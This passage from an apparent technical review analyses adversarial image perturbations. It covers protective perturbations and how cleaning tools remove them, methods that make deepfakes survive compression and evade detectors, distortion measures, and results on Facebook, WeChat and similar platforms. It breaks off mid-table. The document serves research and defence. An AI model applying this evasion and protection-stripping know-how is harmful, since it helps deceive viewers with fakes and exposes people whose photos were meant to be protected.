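Fardin and colleagues measured protection by a proxy, the generator's error in removing noise from a protected photo, rather than by training DreamBooth on the photos and examining the images it generated. They tested four photos at nine quality factors, and MetaCloak-JPEG had a higher average error than PhotoGuard at all nine. The two methods distorted the photos by similar amounts, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.7 decibels for MetaCloak-JPEG and 32.3 for PhotoGuard. The table gives the average error and standard deviation at four of the quality factors.

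| Quality factor | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 ± 0.070 | 0.269 ± 0.118 | 0.481 ± 0.134 |
| 90 | 0.238 ± 0.114 | 0.215 ± 0.084 | 0.304 ± 0.175 |
| 60 | 0.156 ± 0.080 | 0.304 ± 0.125 | 0.320 ± 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.241 ± 0.089 | 0.194 ± 0.087 | 0.339 ± 0.140 |

The spreads are wide and mostly overlap. The gain over PhotoGuard is largest at quality 100 and smallest at quality 60, although Fardin and colleagues write that the largest gains come with strong compression. At five of the nine settings, photos protected with PhotoGuard had a lower error than unprotected ones, so the proxy is either very noisy or a poor measure of what PhotoGuard does. The comparison also favours MetaCloak-JPEG, because MetaCloak-JPEG maximises this error directly, whereas PhotoGuard targets the encoder.

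Fardin and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the proxy. Their claim to be the first to make perturbations survive JPEG by passing gradients through it is wrong, because Shin and Song did that in 2017, and Aneja and colleagues did it for protective perturbations on face photos in 2021. Even the narrower claim, to be the first to use the straight-through estimator for this, leaves out Reich's earlier tests of it in attacks on a classifier.

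### Later tests of ordinary compression

One way to avoid the rounding problem is to add the perturbation after rounding. *DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) runs the first half of JPEG on a photo, changes the quantised coefficients by up to one step each, and decodes the result. The optimiser only needs gradients through the decoder, which has no rounding step to block them. Bala and colleagues write that earlier protections usually fail once someone saves the photo as a JPEG, and report that theirs lasts better over a wide range of quality factors.

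The default setting uses the JPEG quantization steps for quality 95, which are very small. At quality 90 the steps are about twice as large, so a coefficient moved one quality-95 step away from zero lands near the threshold between rounding to zero and rounding to the next value. At much lower qualities it would round back to zero, so any remaining protection must come from coefficients that started closer to a rounding threshold. The person protecting the photo can design for a lower quality, but this makes every change larger.

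In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) are more hopeful about existing protections, concluding that routine processing is generally not enough to defeat them. They perturbed photos and artworks with PhotoGuard and three similar methods at a budget of 12/255. With PhotoGuard, a protected image's similarity to the original was 0.900 before and 0.890 after compression at quality 50.

Unlike the test PhotoGuard failed in 2023, this one compares features of the protected image with those of the original, so it doesn't show whether a later edit would fail. Compression alone also lowered the similarity of unprotected images, from 1.000 to 0.975. The drop in similarity due to PhotoGuard therefore shrank from 0.100 to 0.085, and the drops due to the other three methods shrank by 13 to 20 per cent. As with the survival rate for MetaCloak-JPEG, most of the perturbations' effect on these features survived,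 but whether an edit fails might depend on the part that was lost.

Tang and Bharati also ran chains of edits mixed with compression, blurring, cropping and other processing. Protected images became less similar to the original than unprotected ones in the same chains, so some protection probably lasted. Their "protection survival ratio" is harder to use because it falls as an edited image becomes less similar to the original. They describe this fall as a loss of protection, but the perturbation is meant to make edits go wrong in this way.

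### Removing the protection on purpose

Someone who downloads a protected image can process it further after the platform has compressed it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested three protection tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against generators that copy an artist's style. They protected 18 images by each of ten artists, cleaned the images with standard image-processing tools and trained a generator on the results. Annotators then compared its pictures with those of a generator trained on unprotected art.

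If the protection had no effect, annotators should prefer pictures generated from protected art over those from unprotected art about half the time. With the most effective cleaning method, they preferred them in more than 40 per cent of comparisons for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the art. With no cleaning, the figure for Glaze was 30 per cent, although Glaze's own evaluation had implied at most 10 per cent. Hönig and colleagues attribute this gap to small differences in how they trained the generator, which an artist can't control.

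General-purpose generators have since made these perturbations easier to remove. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, used models that rewrite an image from a text instruction, without adapting them to the particular protection. One test used UnGANable, which stops a face generator from reproducing a person's photo accurately enough to manipulate it. They kept only photos that UnGANable had protected successfully, so the generator's copy matched the person in none of them before cleaning, but it matched in 77.8 per cent after cleaning with the best open model. Simple smoothing raised the rate to 63 per cent, so these perturbations were fragile even without a modern generator.

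Pleimling and colleagues then tried to make two protections survive the cleaning by including the cleaning model in their optimisation, as TAFIM does with JPEG. Both attempts failed. One possible reason is that JPEG only rounds an image's coefficients, whereas a generator can redraw the image based on what it has learned from ordinary images, so less of the perturbation survives.

They see more promise in low-frequency perturbations because of their results with VINE, an invisible watermark that uses coarse patterns. VINE's detector still found 87.8 per cent of the watermarks after the most effective cleaning. But much of the pattern lay along the image's edges, so trimming less than 1 per cent of the picture cut detection to 6.6 per cent. A perturbation that resists compression and even a generator can therefore still fail after a small crop.

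### Who moves last

The deeper problem for protection is that a photo's perturbation cannot change once someone has collected the photo, so it has to work against every later model. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game in which a person perturbs a photo, someone collects it, and the collector then chooses how to train a recognition model.

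A collector can defeat the protection on a photo by waiting for a newer face recognition model. Fawkes, a tool released in July 2020 to protect photos from face recognition, did not work against MagFace, a model released in March 2021. A collector who doesn't want to wait can run the public protection tool on other people's photos and train a model to ignore the perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there will be no arms race, since a better tool cannot protect photos already collected. Glaze's developers released a version designed to counter the methods of Hönig and colleagues, but art that people had already downloaded remained vulnerable.

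The order is different when someone tries to get a fake past a detector.

| | Protecting a photo | Evading a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits first | The person who posts the photo | The detector's operator |
| Who can adapt to that choice | The downloader | The person who uploads the fake |
| Who processes the file last | The downloader | The platform |
| Who can try again | The downloader, with the same file | The uploader, with a new file |

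Radiya-Dixit and colleagues write that evasion favours the attacker because the defender has to commit to a model first. That is true of the detector, but in the third row, the platform has some of the downloader's advantage because the fake's perturbation is also fixed once it is uploaded. The platform can then process the fake again or run a newer detector on it.

A platform benefits from processing photos after they have been perturbed mainly if it keeps some of the processing secret or changes it after the upload. If it always compresses files in the same way, an uploader can measure that compression and optimise the perturbation for it, as Liu and colleagues did for Facebook. But an extra JPEG save that they had not optimised for cut their success rate by more than half.

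A platform has other disadvantages compared with a downloader. A downloader editing a stolen photo can see whether the edit worked, try another method if it didn't, and work on one picture for an hour. A platform doesn't know which uploads are fake and has to process all of them without flagging too many real photos.

Repeated attempts help both a downloader trying to remove a photo's protection and an uploader trying to get a fake past a detector. If a protection had a 90 per cent chance of withstanding each cleaning method, and the methods were independent, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of withstanding ten of them. Under the same assumption, an uploader whose fakes each had a 10 per cent chance of passing a detector would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one of ten through. Real attempts are not independent. A platform can also limit accounts or queries, but it can't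 stop people from working on a file they have already downloaded.

A protected photo may also need to stay protected for as long as the person's face is recognisable, which could be decades. A fake video about an election may only have to pass as real for a day, because a better detector a year later could expose it but would be too late to affect the vote.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add an argument that applies only to protection. If people can still recognise what is in a perturbed photo, some process can recover that information, because human vision does. An imperceptible perturbation therefore can't defeat every possible model, although the argument doesn't show a downloader how to build one that works. There is no similar guarantee that a detector can identify a perturbed fake, because people can't always tell even the unperturbed fake from a photograph, as with the Chameleon images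 in Mavali and colleagues' tests.

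## What survival costs in visible distortion

A perturbed picture has to look acceptable to people, whether the perturbation hides a fake or protects a photo. Larger perturbations often survive better, and the one-step perturbations tested by Dziugaite and colleagues resisted JPEG compression better as their size increased. But larger perturbations are also easier to see. An attacker therefore has to accept some extra distortion for the perturbation to survive, though a better method can reduce the amount.

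### Four measures of distortion

The perturbation budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. This measure ignores how many values change and how the changes are arranged. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) counts every change:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

PSNR compares the maximum possible pixel value with the root-mean-square change in pixel values (RMSE) on a logarithmic scale. A higher PSNR means less distortion, and a gain of 6 decibels means the RMSE is about half as large. PSNR doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged in the image.

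The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of brightness in a window, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images. The constants c₁ and c₂ are usually 6.5 and 58.5. Identical images score 1. The table shows the three measures for changes of 8 levels in a small grey patch.

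| Change | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random +8 or −8, flat patch | 8 | 30.1 | 0.48 |
| Random +8 or −8, strongly textured patch | 8 | 30.1 | 0.97 |
| +8 everywhere, flat patch | 8 | 30.1 | 0.998 |

Only SSIM accounts for the way texture hides noise, but it is insensitive to small shifts in average brightness. If a perturbation brightens one broad area and darkens the next, most windows still score close to 1, even if viewers can see blotches in a clear sky. Compression tends to preserve broad changes like these, so SSIM may understate how visibly a perturbation must distort an image to survive.

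Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal features. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean less similarity. LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial changes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images such a metric scores as closer to a reference.

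LPIPS and SSIM can also disagree. At a budget of 3/255, both attacks by Demchenko and colleagues had an SSIM of about 0.96, but their LPIPS scores were 0.24 and 0.38. The attack that scored 0.38 maximises an LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction, which may inflate its score. JPEG compression scored lower on LPIPS than the attacks despite causing significant artefacts, so LPIPS may be a poor guide to how a compressed image looks.

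Small shifts make all pixel-based comparisons less reliable. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slightly rotated or shifted image looks almost the same as the original but differs greatly from it pixel by pixel. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) cites earlier work that found the same weakness in SSIM and similar measures. Anyone comparing a cropped or resized upload with the original therefore has to align the two first.

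### Why surviving more transformations costs more

Athalye and colleagues observed that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations. For example, surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. They also expected that a more accurate printer would have let them use smaller perturbations on their printed objects.

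A perturbation that works for a wide range of transformations also works for any narrower range within it, so widening the range can never shrink the smallest successful perturbation.

Geometry explains why it usually gets larger. For small changes, a detector's score is roughly linear, so each transformed version of an image has one direction of change that lowers the "fake" score fastest. Suppose a perturbation of length m in that direction is just enough to fool the detector on one version. If another version needs the same length in a direction at an angle θ to the first, the shortest perturbation that works for both lies halfway between them and has length

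m / cos(θ/2)

The shortest perturbation that works for both versions is 15 per cent longer than m when their directions are 60 degrees apart, 41 per cent longer at 90 degrees, and twice as long as m at 120 degrees. If the directions are opposite, no perturbation works for both. For k versions whose directions are all at right angles to each other, the shortest length is m√k.

Compression also increases the distortion needed, because it erases some of the patterns that affect the score. If a share f of the gradient's squared length lies in patterns that survive, a perturbation limited to those patterns has to be 1/√f times as long to change the score as much as before. If f is 1/9, it has to be three times as long. A detector that depends on fine detail should therefore take a large perturbation to fool after compression.

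The perturbations that survive are also easier to see. JPEG mostly discards detail that people overlook, and Das and colleagues expected it to remove perturbations because many of them are hidden in that detail. To survive JPEG, a perturbation has to use coarser patterns, which are especially noticeable in smooth areas such as sky or skin.

A perturbation should be both harder to see and more likely to survive compression in textured areas, such as hair or grass, than on a smooth cheek. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) uses models of the just-noticeable difference, first developed for image compression, to estimate how far each part of an image can change before anyone notices. These models account for brightness and for the way contrast and detail mask a change. Textured areas also have DCT coefficients further from zero, where a small shift is more likely to change the rounded value.

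### Size and method in the face-video attacks

In the tests by Hussain and colleagues on XceptionNet, EOT's large advantage after MJPEG compression came partly from its larger perturbations. Their largest pixel change averaged 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.004 for the plain attack.

Hussain and colleagues also compared the two attacks at the same perturbation size, 0.008, or about 2 levels out of 255. The table shows success rates (%) after MJPEG compression.

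| Fake videos | Plain, 0.004 | Plain, 0.008 | EOT, 0.008 | EOT, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 43.11 | 60.36 | 75.06 | 98.71 |
| Face2Face | 52.50 | 80.69 | 90.20 | 99.00 |
| FaceSwap | 43.13 | 59.63 | 76.12 | 95.33 |
| NeuralTextures | 95.10 | 98.08 | 98.48 | 99.89 |
| All | 58.46 | 74.69 | 84.96 | 98.23 |

Doubling the size of the plain perturbations raised the overall success rate by 16.2 percentage points. Switching to EOT at the same size added 10.3 points, and increasing the EOT perturbations to full size added another 13.3. Size therefore accounts for 29.5 points of the 39.8-point total increase, or about three quarters, and EOT for the rest.

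This split is only approximate, because EOT's effect may depend on the perturbation size, and there are no results for a plain attack at 0.013 or for EOT at 0.004. EOT's share also varied by type of fake, from 0.4 points on NeuralTextures, where the plain attack already worked nearly every time, to 16.5 points on FaceSwap.

The two attacks may also have differed in visibility, even with the same maximum change. The EOT attack probably used broader patterns, which people see more easily. If so, its advantage would have been smaller than 10.3 points at equal visibility. Hussain and colleagues report no PSNR, SSIM or viewer ratings that could confirm this.

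The distortion added by EOT varied widely between the other two detectors. On MesoNet, the average largest change was 3.6 times as large with EOT, for a gain of only 6.8 points after MJPEG. On the seven-frame detector, it was 1.6 times as large, for a gain of 22.3 points. Neither result has a comparison at equal perturbation size, so it isn't clear how much of these gains came from EOT itself.

### Equal distortion on real platforms

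The method mattered much more in the platform tests by Liu and colleagues. They matched the average size of their plain and upload-resistant Carlini-Wagner perturbations, so size explains almost none of the difference in their results. They measured size as ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, which were scaled from 0 to 1.

| Classifier and platform | Size, plain | Size, resistant | Success after upload, plain | Success after upload, resistant |
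|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Facebook | 0.784 | 0.747 | 19.0% | 70.5% |
| Inception v3, Facebook | 0.742 | 0.741 | 26.5% | 88.0% |
| VGG-19, Facebook | 0.591 | 0.601 | 12.0% | 70.0% |
| VGG-19, QQ | 2.305 | 2.227 | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| VGG-19, WeChat | 2.953 | 2.942 | 22.0% | 65.0% |

On ResNet-50, the resistant perturbations were slightly smaller, but their success rate after upload was 51.5 percentage points higher. This gain is five times EOT's gain on XceptionNet at equal perturbation size. One likely reason is that the plain Carlini-Wagner attack is an unusually fragile baseline, because it stops just past the decision boundary. Hussain and colleagues' plain attack at 0.008 already had some margin, since it was twice the size needed to succeed on an uncompressed file.

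Making the perturbations larger helped the plain Carlini-Wagner attack only slightly. When Liu and colleagues sent perturbations with an average size of 0.591 through WeChat, 16.5 per cent succeeded. With perturbations five times as large, 22.0 per cent did.

These results also give a rough estimate of how much more distortion a harsher platform requires. The resistant perturbations were 4.9 times as large on WeChat as on Facebook, which lowered PSNR by nearly 14 decibels, yet they succeeded slightly less often. If the images measured 256 by 256 pixels, the typical change in pixel value on WeChat was still only about 1.7 levels. Fooling an unknown deepfake detector may take much more distortion than fooling a known object classifier.

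### Image quality in the attacks on generated images

Mavali and colleagues measured several aspects of image quality for their five attacks at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the detectors' average AUROC after medium degradation, which is 80.1 for unperturbed images.

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | AUROC after medium degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-surrogate PGD | 33.97 | 0.917 | 0.093 | 57.6 |
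| Ensemble | 34.07 | 0.921 | 0.092 | 16.4 |
| Diverse-input | 31.63 | 0.871 | 0.161 | 1.5 |
| Universal | 32.48 | 0.875 | 0.156 | 41.0 |
| Query | 49.52 | 0.943 | 0.053 | 65.7 |

The diverse-input attack survived best and had the worst quality scores. Its PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 6.7 levels, against 5.0 for the ensemble attack. Changing every value by the full 8 levels would give a PSNR of 30.1, so the diverse-input attack used most of its budget on most pixels. The study's appendix gives different AUROC figures but ranks the attacks in the same order.

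But more distortion did not guarantee survival. The universal pattern distorted images almost as much as the diverse-input attack, as measured by SSIM and LPIPS, but lost far more of its effect. Single-surrogate PGD and the ensemble attack produced images of nearly the same quality, yet the ensemble attack was much stronger after degradation.

Mavali and colleagues say the universal attack's quality is on par with PGD's, because the two have similar combined quality scores (55.14 and 58.12 out of 100). That score includes the average perturbation, which seems to be in different units for different attacks. A budget of 8/255 allows an average change of at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The universal attack's figure, 0.020, is within that limit, but the figures for the other four attacks range from 0.058 to 0.108. The combined score therefore probably makes the universal pattern look better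 than it was.

They also tried budgets of 4/255 and 16/255. Larger budgets clearly reduced image quality but made most of the attacks only slightly stronger. They conclude that the optimisation technique matters more than the budget, but they did not compress or otherwise degrade the attacked images in this comparison. At 8/255, the ensemble and diverse-input attacks already reversed the detectors' rankings almost completely, so a larger budget could improve them little. It could still have pushed images further past the decision boundary, but that would help only after compression.

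A more useful test would compare a diverse-input attack at 4/255 with an ensemble attack at 8/255, after degrading both. A 4/255 budget keeps PSNR at or above 36.1 dB, so the diverse-input images would have the better PSNR. If their perturbations still survived better, random resizing would be the reason.

A larger perturbation budget sometimes made fakes easier for the commercial detector Hive to catch, at least before they were shared. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered Hive's average AUROC from 86.8 to 76.6, but raised the share of perturbed fakes from Chameleon that it caught from 72.0 to 82.0 per cent.

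### The copy that viewers see

Most people see a shared image only after the platform has compressed it. The quality scores above compare the perturbed file with the original before compression, so they may not match what viewers notice. Mavali and colleagues argue that applying the same degradation to both images would not change their relative quality.

JPEG affects the two images differently, though. Rounding can erase a shift in a DCT coefficient, which makes the perturbed and clean copies more alike, or enlarge it, which makes them less alike. In the earlier example, a shift of 12 became 40, which for most wave patterns turns a ripple of about 3 pixel levels into one of about 10.

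Compression can therefore make a perturbation less visible overall while exaggerating it in a few blocks. It also adds artefacts that may disguise the perturbation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Facebook's changes were larger than the faintest perturbations and probably hid them. Facebook's changes would hide a diverse-input perturbation less well, since its typical change is 6.7 levels and Facebook's is 4.7.

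An attacker gains little from fine detail that disappears on upload, unless a detector also checks the original file. The part of the perturbation that still fools a detector after compression remains in the copy that people see. Athalye and colleagues' original form of EOT suits this situation because, if the transformations included compression, its distance limit would apply to the image viewers see rather than the file the attacker uploads.

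Visibility also depends on what viewers expect. They might take the meme-style strips of Budhkar and colleagues for part of a picture's design, even if they can see the pattern. None of the four measures of distortion accounts for this.

### Studies with human viewers

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked 18 people to compare 360 perturbed images side by side with their originals and rate each difference from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". They made the images by applying six attacks, each at five strengths, to 12 ImageNet photographs. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.936 with SSIM and 0.977 with a measure called most apparent distortion.

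*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in tests with people that none of the measures it tried, which were pixel distances, SSIM and a distance based on a deep network, matched human perception. It concentrated on small changes, whereas Fezza and colleagues deliberately covered everything from invisible to severe damage. This could explain why the studies disagree, because a measure can separate a ruined image from a clean one more easily than it can rank two faint perturbations.

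In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with how easily people noticed different attacks. That supports using LPIPS to compare types of attack, but it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether someone will notice a perturbation in a particular image.

In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) excluded RAID, a benchmark of perturbed fakes, from their tests because of its poor image quality, which they also checked by eye. Kernel inception distance compares a set of fakes with a set of real images, and lower scores are better. RAID scored 0.026, against 0.008 for another collection. The two collections contain different images, so the difference does not cleanly measure the perturbations' effect.

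There seems to be no published study in which people judged adversarial perturbations after an upload or simulated re-encoding. Fezza and colleagues cropped their photographs to avoid distortion from resizing. Their side-by-side test was also stricter than ordinary browsing, where nobody has the original for comparison. To test shared fakes, researchers would need to show people perturbed and unperturbed copies after the same upload and ask whether either looked suspicious.

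## When lossy sharing protects a detector and when it weakens it

Re-encoding a perturbed fake damages both the perturbation and the traces of generation that the detector relies on. It helps the detector only if the perturbation loses more of its influence on the score than the traces do.

### Two effects of one compression

Suppose fakes score T points higher than real images on average, and a perturbation lowers a fake's score by P points. After compression, a share t of the traces' effect remains, and a share r of the perturbation's. The gap between fakes and real images changes from T − P to tT − rP, so compression helps the detector only if

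(1 − r) · P > (1 − t) · T

If nobody has perturbed the fakes, P is 0 and any loss of traces narrows the gap. If somebody has perturbed them, light compression may help, because rounding easily removes small scattered changes. Once most of the perturbation is gone, stronger compression mainly removes traces.

The table shows an invented case with T = 4 and P = 6, in which scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

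| Compression | t | r | Gap, unperturbed | Gap, perturbed | AUROC, unperturbed | AUROC, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 92 | 24 |
| Light | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 90 | 66 |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 66 | 58 |

As compression gets stronger, the AUROC on perturbed images rises from 24 to 66 and then falls to 58. With strong compression, the perturbation lowers the AUROC by only 8 points, so the attack looks almost harmless, but the detector still does worse than it did with light compression.

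The values of t and r depend on the detector. If it relies on traces as faint as the perturbation, the traces and the perturbation may disappear together, leaving no helpful range.

### Comparing like with like

AUROC on perturbed images, like attack success rates, should be compared with results on unperturbed images after the same compression. Comparing it with results on the uncompressed originals mixes the effect of the perturbation with the effect of compression.

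In the tests by Mavali and colleagues, the harshest degradation raised the average AUROC under the ensemble attack from 0.1 to 50.0. The same processing lowered the average for unperturbed images by 20.9 points, to 66.6, so the perturbations still reduced AUROC by 16.6 points.

An AUROC of 50 is also no better than guessing. Mavali and colleagues report the share of fakes a detector catches when its threshold allows false alarms on 5 per cent of real images. A detector that guessed at random would catch 5 per cent. Under the ensemble attack, the harsh processing raised the share from 0.0 to 8.0 per cent. Without an attack, the processing lowered it from 59.7 to 34.8 per cent.

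Tests also need to apply the same compression to real and fake images. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) tested detectors on face swaps after JPEG compression and reports that some scored all the compressed images as fake, which improved their results. On a platform that compresses everything, a detector like that would flag real photographs as well.

### The crossover in reconstruction-based detectors

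Demchenko and colleagues measured both parts of this pattern. They attacked three detectors that treat a small reconstruction error as a sign of a fake, using two attacks designed to increase that error. One moves the image's compact code as far as possible from the original. The other directly maximises the difference between the image and its reconstruction.

The researchers perturbed 300 fakes from three generators and left 100 real photographs unperturbed. At a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC had generally fallen to 50 or below. They then applied JPEG compression and blur at increasing strengths.

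Compression at quality 90 slightly improved average detection of the perturbed fakes, for both attacks and at every budget shown. Stronger compression more than cancelled this gain, and blur produced a similar pattern. Detection of unperturbed fakes worsened as distortion increased. When Demchenko and colleagues compared distorted, perturbed fakes with equally distorted real photographs, the fakes generally still passed as real.

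The gain at quality 90 was probably small because the rounding is mild. The standard luminance steps run only from 2 to 24 at that setting, which leaves much of a perturbation of several levels intact. The later loss also fits how these detectors work. The generator does not produce JPEG artefacts, so compression may raise a fake's reconstruction error, as the attack does. Compression may also lower the error of real photographs by removing fine detail, which contributes most to that error. The test used only 100 real photographs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

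### What processing costs without an attack

Light JPEG compression usually reduces a detector's accuracy only slightly, but strong compression can reduce it a lot. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on 20 sets of images, with no attack and no retraining. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and on fake images, in per cent. CuRe is the detector the paper introduces.

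| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 90 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| DRCT | 73.4 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| DDA | 85.0 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 74.7 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 90.4 |

No detector lost more than 3 points at quality 90, which is close to Facebook's usual setting in Liu and colleagues' uploads. At quality 30, the losses ranged from 2.4 points for CuRe to 16.6 for GAPL. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a larger drop at quality 30, from 86.2 to 52.3 per cent accuracy, for a classifier built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model.

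Longer chains of processing do more damage. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) generated each fake from a description of a real photograph, so that a detector could not separate the two by subject matter. They then applied one to five kinds of processing to each image, such as blur, noise, cropping and compression, and shrank most images afterwards. On their hardest test set, with 60,000 real photographs and fakes from seven openly available generators, they compared each image with its processed version.

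| Type of detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, processed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on REALIS | 87 | 65 |
| General vision-language models | 73 | 59 |
| Existing detectors, not retrained | 72 | 54 |

DMID, retrained on REALIS, had the highest score on clean images but fell to about 63 after processing, while a retrained UnivFD still scored about 76.

These losses are larger than a single upload would normally cause. The mildest JPEG setting in REALIS is quality 45, below even WeChat's usual 58, and nearly half of the transformations used one of the two strongest of five levels. Dell'Anna and colleagues measured an average PSNR between 36.2 and 39.3 decibels after real uploads to Facebook, Telegram and X. JPEG at the mildest REALIS setting gives 36.9 before any other step in the chain. This comparison is rough because the images differ, but REALIS seems closer to a picture that many people have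 edited and reposted than to one fresh upload. Some of its chains also include invisible watermarks or adversarial perturbations, although those perturbations target general image networks, not the detectors.

In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned online advice from 220 public sources into 156 image-processing tools, without using feedback from any detector, and applied them to 105 generated images. The success rate is the share of initially detected fakes that passed as real at one or more of five settings.

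| Detector | Fakes detected at first | Average tool | Strongest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 3.22% | 45.54% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 4.84% | 25.25% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 11.60% | 46.88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 21.87% | 66.67% |
| CommForensics | 48 | 21.77% | 95.83% |
| AIDE | 85 | 23.10% | 100.00% |

The averages are a better guide to accidental damage, because a person sharing a picture does not pick the tool that works best against a particular detector, but even they are somewhat high. If only one of the five settings worked on each successful image, a setting chosen at random would succeed a fifth as often, on 0.6 per cent of FakeVLM's images and 4.6 per cent of AIDE's.

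The processing could also be much more visible than the changes caused by an upload. Li and colleagues kept any output with an SSIM of at least 0.75, whereas Dell'Anna and colleagues measured average SSIMs of 0.92 to 0.95 on the three platforms. Some of the advice was explicitly about evading detectors, so the benchmark covers more than ordinary editing.

### Errors towards "real" and towards "fake"

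JPEG compression seems to weaken detectors mostly by making them miss fakes. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports that compression made most detectors miss more fakes, but left the scores of real images almost unchanged and caused no extra false alarms.

An extreme case is NPR, a detector that measures relationships between neighbouring pixels. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on text-heavy images, such as receipts, posters and tables, made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. NPR caught 81 per cent of the fakes before compression but almost none after compression at quality 65.

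Wang and colleagues conclude that compression largely removes the features that NPR uses. But a fairly strong blur barely changed NPR's accuracy, and blur should destroy more fine detail than JPEG does at that quality. NPR may instead treat JPEG artefacts as a sign of a real photograph. The fakes in this collection were PNG files and some of the real images were JPEGs, so the difference in format could explain part of NPR's high score on the original files.

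Vision-language models instead err towards "fake". In Gushchin and colleagues' tests, every group of transformations made these models flag more real photographs as fake and miss fewer fakes, even though they became worse at telling the two apart. A test on fakes alone would have shown this as an improvement. Li and colleagues tested no real photographs, so their benchmark can reveal missed fakes but not false alarms.

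Conventional detectors generally produced more misses and more false alarms, and JPEG and repeated compression especially increased misses. Neural codecs mainly caused false alarms, perhaps because they reconstruct the picture with a neural network, which leaves traces that resemble a generator's. Gushchin and colleagues write in their introduction that false alarms account for most of the damage from processing, but their results by type of transformation are more mixed.

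A platform can correct part of this by setting the detector's threshold using images that have gone through its own compression. That works if compression moves all scores in the same direction by a similar amount. A new threshold can't restore a difference between real and fake images that compression has removed.

### Tolerating compression is not tolerating an attack

Developers can also train a detector on compressed images. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* proposes showing the detector clean and degraded copies of each image and penalising it when its features or predictions differ between the two. This should reduce the accuracy lost to ordinary processing, but it does not prepare the detector for a perturbation that an attacker calculates from its gradient.

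Carlini and Farid showed the difference in 2020 in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. They attacked a detector whose developers had blurred and compressed some of its training images. The detector's AUROC was 97 out of 100 on the original files and stayed above 94 after further JPEG compression and blur, and its developers had also found that it tolerated resizing. Using the detector's parameters, Carlini and Farid reduced its AUROC to 0.05 by changing pixel values by at most one level.

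They then attacked the detector without using its parameters. They trained a smaller surrogate, which had an AUROC of only 85, and used it to compute perturbations, again with a budget of 1/255. These perturbations lowered the target detector's AUROC from 96 to 22.

The number of colour values in an image helps explain the contrast. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If the detector's score is roughly linear and about equally sensitive to all of them, changing every value by one level in the worst direction moves the score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as choosing each direction at random. Compression errors are not random noise, but nobody chooses them to fool the detector. Training on compressed images therefore exposes the detector to damage that occurs by chance, but not to the worst case.

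Carlini and Farid found that their one-level white-box perturbations could also survive JPEG compression, although they do not give the quality factor. The average perturbation followed JPEG's grid of 8 by 8 pixel blocks, and they suspected that the detector had learned a JPEG artefact from its training data. If so, cropping the image to shift the grid might have weakened the attack, but they did not test this. They report no results for the surrogate attack after compression.

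### Combining a robust detector with re-encoding

Re-encoding is more useful when the detector can already resist much of the perturbation. Mavali and colleagues replaced UnivFD's CLIP network with RobustCLIP, a version made by adversarial training, which repeatedly computes perturbations against a network and trains it to resist them. They retrained only the final layer to separate real images from fakes. They tested two versions, UnivFD-R2 and UnivFD-R4, whose networks were trained on perturbations with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The attacks had a larger budget of 8/255.

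| Detector and images | AUROC, no degradation | Medium | High |
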